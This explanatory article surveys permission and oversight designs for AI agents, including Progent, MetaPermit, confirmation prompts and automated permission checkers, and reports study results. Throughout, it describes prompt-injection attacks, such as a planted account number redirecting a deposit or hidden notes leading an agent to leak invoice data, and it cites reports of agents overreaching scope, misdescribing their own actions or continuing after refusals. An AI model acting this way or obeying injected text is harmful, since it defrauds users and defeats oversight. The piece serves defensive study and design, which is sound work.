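MiniScope sets permissions for groups of operations, while *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can also restrict the arguments in each call. A Progent rule names a tool, says whether to allow or forbid it, and sets conditions on the values in the call, much like the payment rule above. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and a call that matches no rule fails. The assistant then gets an error message explaining why, so it can try another way to finish the task.

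A model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before it has read anything an attacker could have altered. But the request rarely contains enough information to finish the job. The dinner assistant, for example, may not learn that it has to fill in a booking form until it reads the restaurant's page. Progent therefore lets the model propose new rules as it goes, and an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares them with the old ones. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that rules *P* allow, a change to *P′* takes effect automatically when *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't. Any other change needs approval.

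*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objected that hostile text in a tool's output could lead an earlier version of Progent to loosen its own rules. With the solver's check in place, the model may still propose a looser rule but can't adopt it without approval.

Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted injections, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The assistant finished about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent. Both results come from GPT-4o, an old model that is easily misled by injections. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resists them better, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

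In these main tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% rate was achieved without anyone rejecting a suspicious request. Most of the improvement came from the initial rules, which alone lowered the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, which suggests that such review need not take much time, at least on tasks like these.

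### MetaPermit and fixed rules about a model's answers

Progent needs new rules for each task. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, use one set for everything. For each tool call, a model answers five questions:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data?
- Does the tool serve the user's goal?
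- Do the call's arguments follow from the request?

The model must choose each answer from a short list, and fixed rules turn the combination of answers into a decision. Suppose a user asks the assistant to refund Bob, and a planted note redirects the money to Eve. The tool still serves the goal, but the recipient doesn't follow from the request, so the software blocks the payment. The assistant receives the reason and can try again with Bob's account. The first two answers depend only on the user's words, which an attacker's web page can't change.

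Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attacks on each of two open models. The success rate fell from 26.5% to zero with Qwen3-235B and from 2.85% to 0.08% with MiniMax-M2.7. An audit found that in the six remaining MiniMax-M2.7 cases, the model had mentioned the attack in its reasoning but had not acted on it.

Under attack, Qwen completed fewer tasks with MetaPermit (50%) than without it (62%). Overall completion was even lower with two rival defences, CaMeL and IPIGuard, at about 42% each. With MetaPermit, completion rose from 54% to 70% on travel tasks, but fell from 45% to 9% on shopping tasks and from 61% to 15% on a group of everyday tasks. The shopping and everyday tasks come from a newer benchmark where the assistant sometimes has to follow useful instructions from third parties. The dinner example is similar because the user never mentions the restaurant's account number. A strict answer to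 the fifth question would block the real deposit, while a lenient one might allow a payment to a false account.

MetaPermit's final step applies fixed rules exactly, but a model still supplies the inputs, so the same call can get different decisions on different runs. When Ma and colleagues submitted 50 calls 20 times each, only 42% of the calls got the same decision every time. The fixed rules still made decisions steadier, as the figure was 32% for a model that simply answered "allow" or "deny".

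### A wrong rule, enforced exactly

Engineers call enforcement deterministic when the same call, checked against the same rule, always gets the same result. Injected text can't override a 40-dollar limit enforced this way, but the code can still approve a call it should block if the limit should have been 30 dollars or if the code receives the wrong number.

*Janus* (2026) uses simulated loans to show the second problem. A model read each request and declared the amount, and a deterministic gate refused any declared amount above the limit. In two sets of tests, the gate refused every loan declared over the limit (20 in one set and 21 in the other). It also paid four loans in one set and three in the other where the model had declared less than the applicant asked for. The gate worked as designed each time, since it wasn't designed to compare the declared amount with the original request.

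The same thing could happen in the dinner example. The user probably doesn't know Trattoria Lucia's account number, so the assistant has to look it up, most likely on the restaurant's website. Suppose Progent starts with a rule that allows a payment of up to 40 dollars to any account. The assistant reads the page, finds the attacker's account number in the hidden line, and proposes a rule that allows payments only to that account. This change allows fewer calls, so it counts as a narrowing and takes effect without approval. The money then goes to the attacker even though the guarantee still holds.

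Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs, and Ma and colleagues describe MetaPermit's guarantee as "architectural rather than semantic". Both systems reliably apply their rules but can't check whether those rules match what the user wants. To protect the deposit, the account number would have to come from a source the attacker can't write to, such as the record of an earlier payment to the same restaurant.

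### What 21 proposals and five products offer

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the 21 proposals, which date from 2024 to 2026. Twelve kept the user's effort low, eleven expressed policies in a formal language or another mathematically grounded form, and twelve enforced them deterministically. They conclude that none fully achieved all three. No proposal came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct.

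The combination may not be quite so rare. The survey lists one system, FORGE, in all three groups: users write policies in plain language, a model compiles them into formal rules, and ordinary code enforces them. Michael and Roesner say that AC4A and another system, PRUDENTIA, come closest without meeting all three criteria, but they don't explain what FORGE lacks. They also assessed the August 2025 version of Progent. In the current version, a model writes the rules and a solver checks changes to them, so it seems to meet all three criteria as well. The survey does establish that the combination is uncommon, but not whether such a system would work for ordinary users, because its groupings describe designs and not how people fared with them.

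The products were less advanced than the proposals. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They connected a Gmail account or a folder and gave each assistant tasks under every available setting. All but ChatGPT's agent mode relied at least partly on repeatedly asking the user for permission. The main alternative was review by a model, over which users had little control. In Codex, for example, users could switch this review on or off only for all tools at once. The products did better than most proposals at letting users change rules later.

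ChatGPT's chat mode required users to approve every action that its permissions covered, and they could not approve actions in advance. Agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no permission settings. It could open Gmail in that browser without the approval required in chat mode, so a user's choices in chat mode gave no protection in agent mode.

Claude let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and the tool call's log recorded that no approval was necessary. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft is fairly harmless, and the researchers had asked for an email. But users who select "Needs approval" would expect to be asked first, and they could only be sure that the tool wouldn't run without their approval by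 blocking it.

### Changes since the walkthrough

Several of these products have changed since June. In August, Anthropic made automated review, which it calls auto mode, the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. On 22 October, it announced the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps, starting the following week. Michael and Roesner had found software deciding in the user's place behind "Needs approval" without announcing it. That kind of automated decision is now an advertised default. OpenAI has also launched dots, with Custom Rules that were released too late for the walkthrough to test.

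In Claude Code, permission rules still matter in auto mode. According to Anthropic's current documentation, blocking rules hold in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks, and a rule to ask still produces a prompt. Auto mode also ignores allow rules broad enough to let any code run. A user who wants certainty about payments can therefore set a rule that blocks them or asks first, which applies regardless of the automated reviewer's decision on a particular call.

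The settings for connectors are less clear. Anthropic still lists the same three options, and gives the example of letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it. "Blocked" works as a user would expect. However, Hartherz writes in *Claude*, a short developer's guide to read-only connectors, that auto mode treats "Needs approval" as allowed. This is one developer's remark about a product that changes often. If it is right, someone who chose "Needs approval" in the spring to see every email before it went out may now have an automated reviewer deciding instead.

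## Asking the user to confirm an action

When a permission rule is set to "ask", the user decides whether to allow the action by responding to a confirmation request. The user can catch mistakes that the rules don't cover, but only if the request shows the important details and the user reads it.

### Which actions deserve a pause

An assistant should ask for confirmation before taking an action that is hard to undo, costs money, reaches other people or discloses private data. In the dinner example, it should ask before messaging the friend or paying the deposit, but not before reading the calendar. A web search usually needs no confirmation either, but a search for "quiet restaurants near the oncology clinic" would reveal something to a search company that the user may not have told anyone. The assistant therefore has to consider what a particular call would do, not only which tool it uses.

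Amazon Web Services advises designers to make riskier actions take more effort to approve. In Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), a user who approves a routine tool call also picks how long the permission lasts: this time, this chat or always. "Always" creates a standing permission, which covers later actions of the same kind. A single consequential action gets its own decision, which the user can't extend to later actions. For an irreversible deletion, the user may also have to type a confirmation phrase before the approve button works.

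People who work with agents every day make similar distinctions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. Yet 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information, the data a consumer assistant usually starts with.

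### What the request has to show

Suppose the assistant is about to pay the deposit and displays only the word "Continue?" with two buttons. The user learns that something is about to happen, but not what. A full request for the same payment could look like this:

```
Pay 40.00 dollars to Trattoria Lucia?

Suppose a user asks an assistant for "dinner on Friday, and pay the $40 deposit". Before paying, the assistant can ask the user to confirm a deposit for a table for two on Friday at 19:30, charged to the Visa ending 2210, with no refund for cancelling after Thursday at 20:00. The confirmation request also shows that the payment will go to account TL-4471, which the user has never paid, and that the account number came from the restaurant's web page at 14:10 that day. It quotes the user's original request alongside these details.

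[Don't pay]     [Pay once]

If you don't answer by 18:00, no payment goes out.
```

The amount and the name let the user catch a 400-dollar charge or the wrong restaurant. Only the account lines could expose an account number planted on the web page, and even then the user has to realise that a new account taken from a web page is worth checking by phone. The refund line states a consequence that isn't in the payment call. The last line repeats the user's own words, so that they can compare the payment with their actual request instead of their memory of it. Cloudscape Design System adds that the approve button should never be preselected for a risky action, since a stray press of Enter could confirm it, and that when a request expires, the assistant should report that nothing ran.

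In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the extra lines help. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or reject 12 proposed actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the request.

| What the request showed | Miss rate | False-block rate | Median time per decision |
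| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. After adjustment, the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The more informative requests also took about twice as long to answer as the short description, and people rejected legitimate actions somewhat more often.

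The log and the restriction matter because an action can look innocent by itself. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows where the file's contents came from and what the user ruled out at the start can tell that the request should be refused. Stating the consequence didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the consequence stated and 7 of 30 with the plain log.

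Even with the best version, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the bad actions. The conditions favoured them, because they had nothing else to do and every second request was bad. Hossain and colleagues expect approving out of habit to become the main danger in ordinary use, where bad requests are rare.

Many real confirmation requests don't explain what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the confirmation prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

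### Why the model shouldn't write the request

The easiest way to produce a confirmation request is to let the model describe what it is about to do. The description can be wrong even without an attacker. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy et al., 2025) reports on eight people supervising commercial agents, where the most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it carried out. In a travel task, the list read "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed 9 July selected. If a hidden instruction has taken over the model, the attacker may influence the description as well. The user would then read "Pay Trattoria Lucia 40 dollars" when the call pays someone else.

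The harness can avoid this by filling in the confirmation request from the tool call itself, which contains the exact recipient, amount and text. Hossain and colleagues built a system in which separate software records every call and its effects and tracks which files came from which. The software never relies on the agent's account of its actions. If the record is incomplete, it marks the gap instead of presenting the action as safe.

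Software of this kind also makes mistakes. In a test with 120 violations, the monitoring software detected 89.2%, and the user never sees a consequence that it misses. A confident but incomplete summary could make people less careful than a plain log would. The harness also has only the information in the call. It can display the account number TL-4471 accurately but can't identify the account's owner, so the name beside the number has to come from a source other than the model, such as the bank.

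### One approval for one action

An accurate request gives little protection if the action changes after the assistant sends the request. The restaurant might raise the deposit to 60 dollars while the request waits on the user's phone. Or the payment service might time out, and the assistant might retry and pay twice. An approval should therefore cover one execution of one exact action, under the conditions the user saw. The 40-dollar rule in the previous section allowed a second deposit because the software didn't count payments. An approval that expires after one use would have prevented the second deposit.

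*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks whether an action is authorized. The system records what the user has authorized, what trusted sources have reported, and what follows from the two. Every entry has a version number and links to the entries it depends on. In the paper's example, a user caps the price of a flight at 100 dollars, and the airline quotes 80. The proposed payment depends on both entries, and the system counts it as authorized because 80 ≤ 100. If the quote rises to 120, it gets a new version number, and the payment based on the old quote becomes invalid.

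When an action passes this check, the system saves a list π of every entry *v* that the decision relied on, with its version number *n* at that moment. Immediately before execution, it looks at the list again and requires

available(*v*) = 1 and version(*v*) = *n*, for every pair (*v*, *n*) in π.

If any entry has changed, the call doesn't run. The execution also has an identifier with a limited number of uses. The system deducts one use before it sends the call, so an accidental repeat can't reuse it. If the assistant changes the recipient or any other argument, the system treats the changed call as a new action.

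Wang and colleagues invalidate only the entries that depend on whatever changed, so a small change doesn't restart the whole approval. Suppose the user has approved flights for two passengers and then moves the second passenger to a later date, where the fare exceeds the cap by 20 dollars. The system asks for a higher limit for that passenger only, and the first passenger's approval stands. It also asks separately about a loss the user may not have noticed. Spending a nonrefundable 500-dollar certificate on a 348-dollar fare forfeits 152 dollars, and approving the payment doesn't count as approving that loss.

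Wang and colleagues tested three models on 50 airline and 114 retail customer-service tasks, for a total of 492 runs. Models made at least one unsafe change in 75 runs when they had only a written policy to follow, in 45 runs with Progent, the rule system described in the previous section, and in 8 runs with the new system. In a separate test, the researchers changed permissions or facts after an action was approved but before it was checked. Reusing the old approval led to unsafe actions in 702 cases, while discarding it and starting again led to none. However, with at most four questions allowed per case, starting again produced a safe and successful result in only 25% of cases, compared with 91.7% when the system asked only about what had changed.

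A language model played the user in the customer-service tasks, and the separate test used fixed answers instead of a user. The results therefore show that binding an approval works when the answers are sound, but a hurried person might answer differently. Developers also have to specify which facts an action depends on for each tool. If they forget one, an outdated approval can still pass the check.

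### When to ask

If an assistant picks the wrong restaurant and asks for confirmation only just before payment, several steps later, the request comes too late to save time. Asking after every step would catch the mistake sooner, but it would save the user little effort compared with booking the table themselves. Zhou and colleagues treated the timing of these requests as a scheduling problem and looked for the checkpoints that would take the least of the user's time overall.

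Their model starts from the chance *p* that the agent gets a step right. If the user has verified everything up to step *i*, the chance that the work is still correct at step *j* is *p*ᵢ₊₁ × … × *p*ⱼ. In their shopping task, the agent took eight steps and got each one right 87.5% of the time, so it finished without a mistake in only 0.875⁸ ≈ 34% of runs. In the other cases, a user who checked only at the end had to search the whole history for the first mistake, correct it and wait while the agent redid everything after it. With T(*i*) as the shortest expected time from a verified step *i* to the end, the expected time with the next check at step *j* is

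t(confirm) + P(all correct) · T(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) · [t(diagnose) + t(correct) + t(redo) + T(*m* − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step *m* between the two checks. The program works backwards from the last step and picks the cheapest next checkpoint for each starting point.

In a test of the schedule, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the midway checks and a single check at the end. Midway checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Midway checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it went wrong late.

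Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, and the accuracy figures came from 2025 agents. The same formula gives fewer checks when the agent is more reliable.

The study also measured time, not harm. Its model assumes that the agent can redo any step, and a final check makes sense only if it can. Checking the dinner arrangements at the end would be useless if the friend had already received an invitation for the wrong evening. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later work examine checks that are mandatory before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The dinner assistant needs an optional check after it chooses a restaurant, to save the user trouble, and a mandatory one before it sends the message or makes the payment.

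### Reading a 93% approval rate

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users had approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97%. The company takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests pay less attention to each one.

The approval rate alone doesn't measure how often reviewers miss bad actions. If 3 in every 100 proposed actions were bad, a reviewer who rejected only those would approve 97%, but so would one who rejected 3% at random. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, in which case approving nearly all of them is correct. Measuring the miss rate requires knowing which actions were bad.

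Anthropic also ran a test in which it knew which commands were dangerous. According to Hyrax, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate. But fatigue can't explain why testers missed about 83% early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, or may have expected the tool to be safe. Anthropic used the test to argue for automated review.

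Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual prompts by reflex. That may be right, but people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to reject a command to list files.

People approved requests carelessly on phones and in web browsers long before AI assistants. The earliest example in the review by Hossain and colleagues is a 2010 field experiment in which Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found that people tend to accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. Two years later, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screen shown before an app was installed. But careless clicking is not inevitable, since Devdatta Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effect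 of browser warnings depended strongly on their design. An AI assistant's requests can be harder to judge because the evidence against an action may lie several steps earlier, which was rarely the case with those screens.

### A simulated day under three designs

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, August 2026) compared three ways of involving the user. The 113 participants, all US residents who didn't work in the software industry, each supervised a scripted assistant through one day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

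One group of 34 people approved or rejected every action. For a second group of 44, a language model let 8 actions through and sent the other 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. All other actions ran automatically.

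The people who wrote their own rules were the least protected. After adjustment, their design blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the design with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rules explain part of this. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the assistant referred most decisions back to them during the day. Of 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 to the user, who approved 133. Users therefore personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that the assistant carried out.

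| Overreach action | Approved when asked about everything | Approved when a model chose what to ask | Approved under the user's "ask" rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
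| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The last column covers only people who had chosen "ask", so it leaves out the strictest participants, who chose "never". This pushes the percentages up but can't account for the whole gap. Even if we counted every action that the rules blocked or allowed automatically as one the user would have refused, the approval rate would be 133 out of 245, or 54.3%, still above both other groups. Yan can't say why. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported feeling firmly in control.

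Some of the approvals are also less alarming than the word "overreach" suggests. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport, and a user who agrees to "Add $12 travel insurance" may simply want insurance. Excluding the airport call, people who decided on every action individually let through 32.4% of the overreach instead of 40.3%. The decisions to let the assistant read private messages or delete a work record are harder to defend. Before the day began, participants had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never", later chose an "ask" rule, and then had to decide on the action itself. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

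All the requests described the action in plain language and included the data, recipient or amount. Poor wording is therefore not the main explanation, although the requests didn't repeat the user's original instructions beside the action.

The simulation has limits. It lasted about 11 minutes, no real money or messages were at stake, and people might guard their own bank records more closely than a fictional traveller's. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment compares whole designs and can't isolate the effect of writing rules. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment, but the result was similar without them, with a gap of 25.0 points. The broad categories may have encouraged people to choose "ask", since a "never" rule on spending would also have stopped the airport ride they needed. That doesn't explain why 23 of the 35 participants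 chose "ask" for private information, where every action was overreach, but they set that rule without knowing which actions would come up.

Rules of this kind also need software that recognises which tools spend, send or delete. Yan set the categories by hand for the experiment and separately tested whether a language model could assign them. On 100 new tools, the model's main label matched the human one 90% of the time, and its full set of labels matched 69% of the time. In a simulation on the wider set of 120 tools, it failed to apply a "never" rule to 14% of the tools it should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut this to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. Most of the errors remained because the model had labelled those tools with high confidence. For five of ten difficult tools, it also gave different action labels on different runs. Yan concludes that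 the model isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

### How practitioners answer requests

In the October 2026 study by Salerno and colleagues, only 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, even though they had real projects at risk and many could read the commands they were approving. About a third (33.6%) said they skim the requests, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they suggest.

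Besides write and delete requests, 63.6% of participants check unexpected requests more carefully, and some are stricter at work than on their own projects. Attention falls with familiarity, time pressure and the number of prompts. One interviewee said that having to approve everything defeated the purpose of a faster tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

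Refusing a request can also have unclear results. One practitioner turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the work. He couldn't tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. In the dinner example, a user who rejects a payment might mean "not this account" or "don't pay anyone". If the request has only one button for both, the assistant may try a different account or another way to pay. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

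### How many requests to send

The argument for fewer requests is that reviewers get tired. Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who has seen only five requests, and may still read each one properly, with one who has seen three hundred harmless requests and is ready to approve a malicious one. If so, asking about every action is less safe than asking about fewer. Too many requests can also lead people to remove the gate. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions that ran under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the same reason for replacing many requests with an automated permission checker. A sandbox had already cut the number of prompts by 84%.

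Anthropic's test gives a rough estimate of how many dangerous actions a shorter list of confirmation requests must include. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 13.6% overall. If a shorter list kept them as alert as they were at the start, but every action left off it ran unchecked, they would catch more in total only if the list included over 80% of the dangerous actions (13.6 ÷ 17 = 0.8). Late in a long session, when testers caught only 5%, a list that included about 30% would be enough. Asking less often therefore helps only if another mechanism can choose well which actions need confirmation, or can stop the dangerous ones left off the list.

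Yan's experiment also gives no sign that a lighter workload makes people more careful from the start. People who answered 18 requests approved a smaller share of the overreach than people who answered 10 or 11. This doesn't refute Turan, because eleven minutes is too short for much fatigue to set in. People who were asked to approve every action let through 40.3% of the overreach but stopped the other 59.7%. If those requests had been removed and not replaced, all of it would have gone through.

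Most of the evidence on fatigue comes from programming, where an agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon. The dinner needs only two confirmation requests, one for the message and one for the deposit. An everyday assistant can stop asking about calendar lookups and drafts with little loss of protection, and still ask before it spends money, contacts other people, discloses private data or does anything that can't be undone. For small reversible actions, Yan suggests replacing the question with a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

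Letting software learn from past approvals which confirmations to skip is riskier. Yan proposes that after several approvals for the same recipient, the system could ask the user to confirm a narrow standing permission. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and shouldn't by itself count as a wish to approve the same thing in future. Yan's system would ask before creating the permission, but a user who has stopped reading requests may approve that one just as quickly.

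## Automated checkers that approve actions for the user

A permission checker answers confirmation requests in the user's place. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, the checker in Claude Code blocked 89% of them, however long the session had lasted, while people blocked 13.6%. Yet in a November 2026 study, three widely used checkers, including Claude Code's, approved most of the out-of-scope actions they reviewed. The two tests used very different actions, which explains much of the difference in results.

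### From tool call to verdict

Many tool calls never reach the checker. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules, then lets read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder run without review, and sends everything else to the checker. In an assistant built the same way, the calendar lookup for the dinner could run without review, but the checker would review the message to the friend and the deposit.

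The checker reads a shortened record of the session. In Claude Code, this contains the user's messages, earlier tool calls other than simple lookups, any standing instructions the user keeps in a file, and the call awaiting a decision. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's checker also gets relevant tool outputs and the updates that the agent showed the user. It can run read-only checks of its own, though it rarely does.

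Claude Code and Qwen Code, a similar programming assistant from Alibaba, decide in two stages. In the first, a model outputs only its decision on whether to block the call, without any reasoning. Claude Code's instructions tell the model to err towards blocking at this stage. Qwen Code's *Auto Mode* puts this stage at about 0.3 seconds. If the model decides not to block the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding, which takes three to five seconds in Qwen Code.

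The second stage receives only the calls that the first stage flagged, so it can remove false blocks but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It can also release a call that should be blocked. In Anthropic's original report on auto mode, from March 2026, the second stage cut false blocks on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate on a set of real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

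Anthropic's checker applies more than twenty blocking rules, such as rules against destroying data or sending it to outsiders, and a short list of exceptions. It also checks whether the user authorized the action. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose by itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" shouldn't cover deleting a batch of them.

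The checker can also enforce limits that users state in conversation. If a user tells Claude Code to wait for a review before publishing something, the checker blocks publishing until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent concludes that the condition has been met. A checker like this could enforce "ask me before you pay" against an agent that ignored it. But the limit exists only in the conversation, which Claude Code condenses when it gets long. If that removes the user's message, the checker can no longer enforce the limit. Anthropic recommends a blocking rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

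When the checker blocks a call, the agent gets a notice and usually tries another way to do the task. Claude Code and Codex instruct it to look for a safer route, not a way around the block. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and Qwen Code does so after three in a row. Codex stops working on the request after three blocks in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can approve a blocked action for one retry, but the checker reviews it again and may still refuse.

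The checking model sometimes gives no usable verdict because it is unreachable, refuses to answer or returns something the software can't read. Claude Code and Qwen Code then block the action, which is known as failing closed. Qwen Code prompts the user after two such failures in a row. Claude Code doesn't notify the user or list the action among recent denials, so a failed check may be hard to notice.

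### Why some checkers don't see tool outputs

An attacker's text usually enters a session through tool outputs. If a restaurant's web page contains instructions to send a bank statement to a stranger, a checker that reads the page might follow them too. Claude Code and Qwen Code therefore withhold tool outputs from their checkers. The checker can still see that the assistant is about to send a bank statement to someone the user never mentioned, and that is enough to justify blocking the call.

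Anthropic also removes the agent's messages so the agent can't persuade the checker to approve a bad call. When the company put the messages and outputs back, the checker missed more of the company's set of dangerous actions, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to judge. Showing the checker only tool calls reduced misses further, but the checker then blocked actions users had clearly requested.

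Withholding outputs from the checker makes it harder for it to tell where a value came from. For the dinner deposit, the checker could compare the amount with the 40 dollars in the request, but it couldn't tell whether account TL-4471 came from the restaurant, came from an attacker or was made up by the model. Claude Code has a similar problem with some deletions, where the command refers to a folder by a label that was defined only in an earlier output. Its checker blocks these deletions until the agent writes out the folder's full location.

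Software can give the checker some facts without exposing it to a stranger's text. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself looks up whether any exists and passes the result to the checker. An assistant could do the same for payments by looking up whether the user has paid that account before.

The checker's share of the protection against injection is hard to measure. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attack attempts in July 2026, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no checker, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted fewer attacks on its own, which left more for a checker to block. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automated review,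 although the review mode also adds a sandbox. The underlying models also differed, so comparing the Claude and Codex results can't show whether reading tool outputs made Codex's checker weaker.

### Formulas for the two rates

To measure a checker, testers need a list of actions and a separate judgement of whether each one was in scope. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if action *i* is out of scope and 0 if the user authorized it. Let *b*ᵢ be 1 if the checker blocks the action and 0 if it approves it. Then

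miss rate = Σ *y*ᵢ(1 − *b*ᵢ) / Σ *y*ᵢ

false-block rate = Σ (1 − *y*ᵢ)*b*ᵢ / Σ (1 − *y*ᵢ)

Both rates are needed to judge a checker, since one that blocks everything never misses an out-of-scope action. A checker that blocked 30% of calls at random would miss 70% of out-of-scope actions and block 30% of authorized ones. The two rates add up to 100% for any checker that blocks at random, so a useful checker's total must be well below that.

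### Three checkers on ambiguous requests

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each assistant worked through 128 computer-administration tasks that involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, or deleting stored files or code branches. Every task came with a list of targets the assistant was allowed to change, and an action counted as out of scope if it touched anything else.

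| Product | Misses | Miss rate | False blocks | False-block rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 | 54% | 19 of 52 | 37% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 | 93% | 12 of 116 | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 | 80% | 15 of 49 | 31% |

The two rates add up to 91% for Claude Code, 103% for Codex and 111% for Qwen Code, so all three did about as well as chance. For each checker, the difference between how often it blocked out-of-scope actions and how often it blocked authorized ones was not statistically significant. The table can't be used to rank the products, because each checker reviewed only its own agent's actions.

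The agents proposed out-of-scope actions far more often when the request was vague. When the user named the exact target, Claude Code and Codex never proposed one, and Qwen Code did so in 3% of requests. When the user gave only a range of ticket numbers and left out the word "my", Claude Code and Qwen Code each proposed out-of-scope actions in 31% of requests, and Codex did so in 75%.

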